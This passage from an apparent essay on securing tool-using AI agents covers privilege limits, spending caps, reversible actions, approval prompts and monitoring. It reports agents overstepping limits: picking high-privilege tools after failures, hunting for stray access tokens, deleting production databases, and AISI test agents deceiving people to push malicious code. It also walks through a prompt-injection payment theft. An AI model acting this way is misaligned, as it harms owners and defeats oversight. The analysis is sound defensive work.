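        "UPDATE customers SET address = ? WHERE id = ?",
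        (address, customer_id),
    )
```

This is the standard defence against SQL injection, and it prevents any value from turning the update into a deletion. The tool should also use a database account that can change only this column, so that a programming error in the tool can't erase a table.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that when an agent wipes a database, the fault lies with the tool rather than the agent. The latest version of his company's database software has no reset command and verifies each step of a change to the database's structure. He has a product to sell, but his reasoning is sound. An agent can't wipe a database with a command that doesn't exist, though this protects the database only if the agent has no other route to it.

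### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

The narrow tool has to replace the broad one, because an agent that has both may well choose the broad one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task alone. It counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool within five turns before trying all the low-privilege ones.

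With no attacker involved, six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Tool failures made the models more likely to use high-privilege tools. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after a single low-privilege tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident at the company, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching through settings and files for other access tokens.

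Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One training method cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompt instructions helped somewhat, though less once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

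These tasks were artificial, and in real systems it is often unclear whether the narrower tool is good enough. Many people would also switch tools after two failures. But the results still undermine a common compromise, in which the developer adds a safe tool, keeps the dangerous one for emergencies and relies on the model to choose correctly between them.

### Open internet access in AISI's July 2026 tests

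Unrestricted internet access is as general as a shell, because it lets an agent contact anyone reachable online. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

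None of the agents broke out of the test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent can do more than its owner meant to authorize. He contrasts it with containment failures, such as this summer's escapes from OpenAI's isolated network. Better isolation would not have prevented AISI's incident, because AISI had chosen to leave the connection open.

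AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its intended scope, although an agent also misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct. It is also unclear when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and the tested configurations are not for sale. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant would behave this way.

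The job only required downloading tools, but the policy also allowed contacting strangers. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It is now adding finer network controls and will require a justification each time an evaluation needs internet access.

### Correct calls with false contents

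A narrower tool restricts what an agent can do, but it can't check whether the values the agent supplies are true. For example, `update_address` accepts a false address. In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the attacks that got past the strictest monitor included a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

Software can catch a false value only by comparing it with a trustworthy record. Before paying an invoice, companies have long compared it with the order an employee placed and the record of what arrived. If the invoice is for €480 and the order is for €450, the payment tool blocks the payment. This check works only if the assistant can't edit the order or the delivery record, since otherwise an attacker would have it make all three match.

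For other values, the company may know only a plausible range. It could have `deploy` reject any update to the price page that lowers a price by more than 10%. This stops an attacker from setting every price to €1, but they could still cut prices by 10% each day, which would bring them below half their original level after a week (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

Ben's summary has no such record or range. A person who knows the report could spot a false sales figure, and another model might, but a deterministic rule has nothing to compare the figure with. The company can only limit the consequences of the error, for example by requiring that nobody approve a budget from a summary alone.

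### Limits on spending and repetition

The daily price cuts show that calls that each pass a check can add up to something the owner would never allow. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep a running total.

Suppose the assistant may pay any registered supplier. The company sets a cap of €500 per payment and €2,000 in any 24 hours. If a is the amount of a proposed payment and S is what the assistant has paid in the preceding 24 hours, the rule is:

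`pay if a ≤ 500 and S + a ≤ 2,000`

The supplier who planted the hidden paragraph is on the register, so the assistant can pay it. Here is a day on which the assistant reads that paragraph at 14:00:

| Time | Proposed payment | S before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | €450 for stationery | €0 | Paid |
| 11:00 | €1,200 for a repair | €450 | Refused, above the cap per payment |
| 14:00 | €500 to the attacker | €450 | Paid |
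| 14:00 | €500 to the attacker | €950 | Paid |
| 14:00 | €500 to the attacker | €1,450 | Paid |
| 14:00 | €500 to the attacker | €1,950 | Refused, above the daily cap |
| 14:01 | €50 to the attacker | €1,950 | Paid |
| 16:00 | €300 for cleaning | €2,000 | Refused, above the daily cap |

The attacker gets €1,550. With only the cap per payment, an assistant making one payment a second could send €1.8 million in an hour. The drawback is that a person must release the repair bill and the cleaner's invoice. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble could use up the allowance every morning.

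The loss keeps growing until someone notices. If the company checks its accounts every d days, it can lose up to 2,000 × d euros between checks, or €14,000 with weekly checks and €60,000 with checks every 30 days. Checking more often lowers this maximum, just as lowering the cap does, but doesn't delay any invoices.

If the software resets the daily total at midnight, an attacker can take €2,000 at 23:59 and another €2,000 two minutes later. If five assistants each have a separate total, the daily maximum rises to €10,000, so the company should keep one total for the bank account. The software should add each payment to that total before sending the payment, as with the count of emails.

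The per-payment cap doesn't change the daily maximum. Its main use is to send large invoices to a person, who can review the few that matter most.

The same method works wherever harm grows with the number of calls. For example, the company might let the assistant correct up to 20 addresses a day. A limit works badly where one call is enough to cause the harm, such as a single email that gives Ben a false figure just before he signs a contract.

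### Two databases deleted with valid permissions

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, his online course platform, in February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' work. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing what it controls.

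Grigorev had moved to a new computer without this file, so Terraform began to create duplicates of everything. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old file from his previous computer. The agent unpacked it, which put the real servers on Terraform's list. When deleting the duplicates one at a time became awkward, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list. Grigorev thought this reasonable and let it run.

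The backups he could see disappeared with the database. Amazon, which hosted it, had kept a copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

In April, an agent working for a customer of the hosting company Railway deleted a database there. Tom's Hardware identifies the customer as the software company PocketOS. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, though Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. The agent used it to request the deletion, and Railway's system carried out the request as it would for any authenticated program. Railway later recovered the data.

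Neither agent bypassed a control. Grigorev had given his agent his own permissions, and in the interview he says he had also told it not to touch production. The token in the PocketOS case was valid, even if nobody had meant the agent to use it.

### Making actions reversible

Both companies had a way to undo deletions, but in each case the agent had enough access to bypass or remove it. Railway kept databases deleted through its website for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which deleted them immediately. Grigorev's nightly backups were tied to the database and were deleted with it. Undo mechanisms protect against a compromised agent only if its credentials don't allow it to remove, shorten or bypass them.

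Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion, whoever requests it. Grigorev added deletion protection and daily backups that Terraform doesn't control. His system also restores a copy of the database every night and queries it to check that the backup works.

The company can give Ana's assistant reversible versions of most of its tools:

| Action | Reversible version | What nobody can undo |
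|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | Hide it for 48 hours, then delete it | Work that people lost while it was missing |
| Publish a page | Publish a test copy first, and keep the old version for rollback | Orders that customers placed at false prices |
| Pay an invoice | Schedule it for the next day | The payment, once it leaves the bank |
| Send an email | Hold it in the outbox for ten minutes | Whatever the recipient has read |

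Software can roll back a page automatically if a test fails, for instance if the page no longer loads. The other delays help only if somebody checks during that time. If a message waits in the outbox for ten minutes while Ana is at lunch, it still goes out.

For irreversible actions, the company can require *two-party release*, in which one party requests the action and another releases it. The monitor checks that an authorized person other than the requester signed the release. The assistant must not have access to that person's credentials. A second agent is a poor choice for the releasing party because it may read the same planted paragraph.

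Two-party release guarantees that the account can't be emptied without someone's consent. Whether that consent means anything depends on how carefully people decide.

### How often people refuse a dangerous request

According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are presumably harmless.

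In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request during a coding session. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Even if real users rejected such commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

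Adding a second approver would still let most dangerous requests through. If each person independently misses 86.4% of dangerous requests, both miss 0.864² ≈ 75% of them. In practice, the second person may be less careful because they know someone else has already looked.

Reports of actual accidents support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. Some reports fall into both groups.

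### What the approver sees

An approval prompt usually shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products are a single line with the raw command. Grigorev had the same problem with `terraform destroy`, which looked sensible, though a list of the servers it was about to remove would not have.

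*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) measured how much better information helps when an action is harmless alone but completes something forbidden. Participants made 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones with each type of display:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% |
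| Log of earlier actions in order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| View organized around consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people what had happened before. The consequence view contained the same facts as the log. Its adjusted advantage was 7.9 points, but the interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may be no better than the log. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

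*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action. A useful prompt asking Ana to release a payment would list the supplier, the amount, the matching order, the total already paid that day and the deadline for cancelling. Ordinary software has to write this text from the actual tool call, because a compromised assistant would describe a theft as a routine invoice.

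### Fewer requests

If reviewers stop reading carefully after a few dozen prompts, the company should limit how many they get. The assistant can act without asking wherever a cap or an undo period already limits the damage, and ask Ana only about payments above €500 and other irreversible actions. That may come to two or three requests a day.

Users seem to think harder about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejected plans were surely turned down for their quality rather than their safety. The assistant also writes its plan before it opens the supplier's document, so an approved plan protects Ana only if software stops the assistant from departing from it.

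A compromised assistant can also wear Ana down with repeated requests. The monitor should therefore record what she has already refused and limit the number of requests per day. It should refuse any request beyond that limit and leave the payment waiting, which is the safe outcome.

### When the facts change after approval

Suppose Ana approves a €900 payment at 10:00, and it goes out at 10:30. In between, someone changes the supplier's bank account number, or Ana's manager withdraws her right to approve payments. Her approval was valid at 10:00 but no longer covers the payment made at 10:30.

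Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, proposes a check at the moment of execution. When someone approves an action, software issues a code:

`τ = MAC_k(action, state, n)`

Here MAC is a keyed function like the HMAC in macaroons, k is a secret key, `action` is the exact call, `state` is the set of facts that justified the approval, and n is a single-use number. Before sending the payment, the software recomputes the code from the current facts. It pays only if the codes match, the approval is still valid and n is unused.

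Shu tested this on 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo. A separate program changed the circumstances after approval, which made 4,403 of the calls invalid and left 5,899 valid:

| What the software checks at execution | Invalid calls executed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only at approval | 4,403 (100%) |
| That the action is the same | 2,665 (61%) |
| That the authority and related facts are the same | 1,719 (39%) |
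| Both | 0 |

Every version let all 5,899 valid calls through. The changes were synthetic, so the table doesn't show how often such changes occur in practice. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks by other researchers, the full check still let 25% of the invalid actions run, because those actions depended on facts that the code didn't include, such as where a piece of data came from. Whoever builds such a check has to list in advance every fact whose change should cancel an approval.

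It would not have saved Grigorev's database. The agent had replaced Terraform's file before it proposed the command, so nothing relevant changed between his approval and the deletion. He was already wrong about the facts when he approved the command, and only a better display could have corrected him.

### Withholding the tool or accepting the remaining risk

Grigorev now runs Terraform commands himself. He says in the interview that a capable agent will find a way around a blocked command, so for anything serious it should have no route to the production database. His reasoning is an argument for withholding a dangerous tool until someone has narrowed what it can do. If one call can destroy the company, even a low probability of that call is too high, and past good behaviour doesn't reduce the damage. Withholding the tool also pushes developers to build the narrower one, which they may never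 do if the general tool seems to work.

The opposing view is that much valuable work can't wait. A coding agent without a shell can hardly test its code, and nobody can list in advance the commands it will need. People also tend to bypass the controls when a ban is strict. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A model trained to stay within its task and monitored by another model may therefore be safer in practice than a rule people switch off.

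The measurements partly support this view. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its paid testers saw, and it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed against it. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

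Monitoring that stops 89% of dangerous commands still lets about a ninth of them run, and each of those does as much damage as it would have without monitoring. Monitoring is therefore a useful addition to hard limits, but a poor substitute for them unless the remaining harm is limited or reversible. Much of the disagreement disappears when people consider a specific tool and the worst it could do.

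Ana's company can allow `pay` now, with its caps and weekly checks, if it can afford to lose €14,000. It can withhold `run_sql` until someone writes `update_address`, which takes an afternoon. The shell is harder because repairing a script means running code. The company can give the assistant a copy of the script and some invented data in an environment with no credentials or network access, and have an employee move the repaired version into use. That employee must first read code that a compromised assistant may have written, and they have no rule for deciding whether it is safe.
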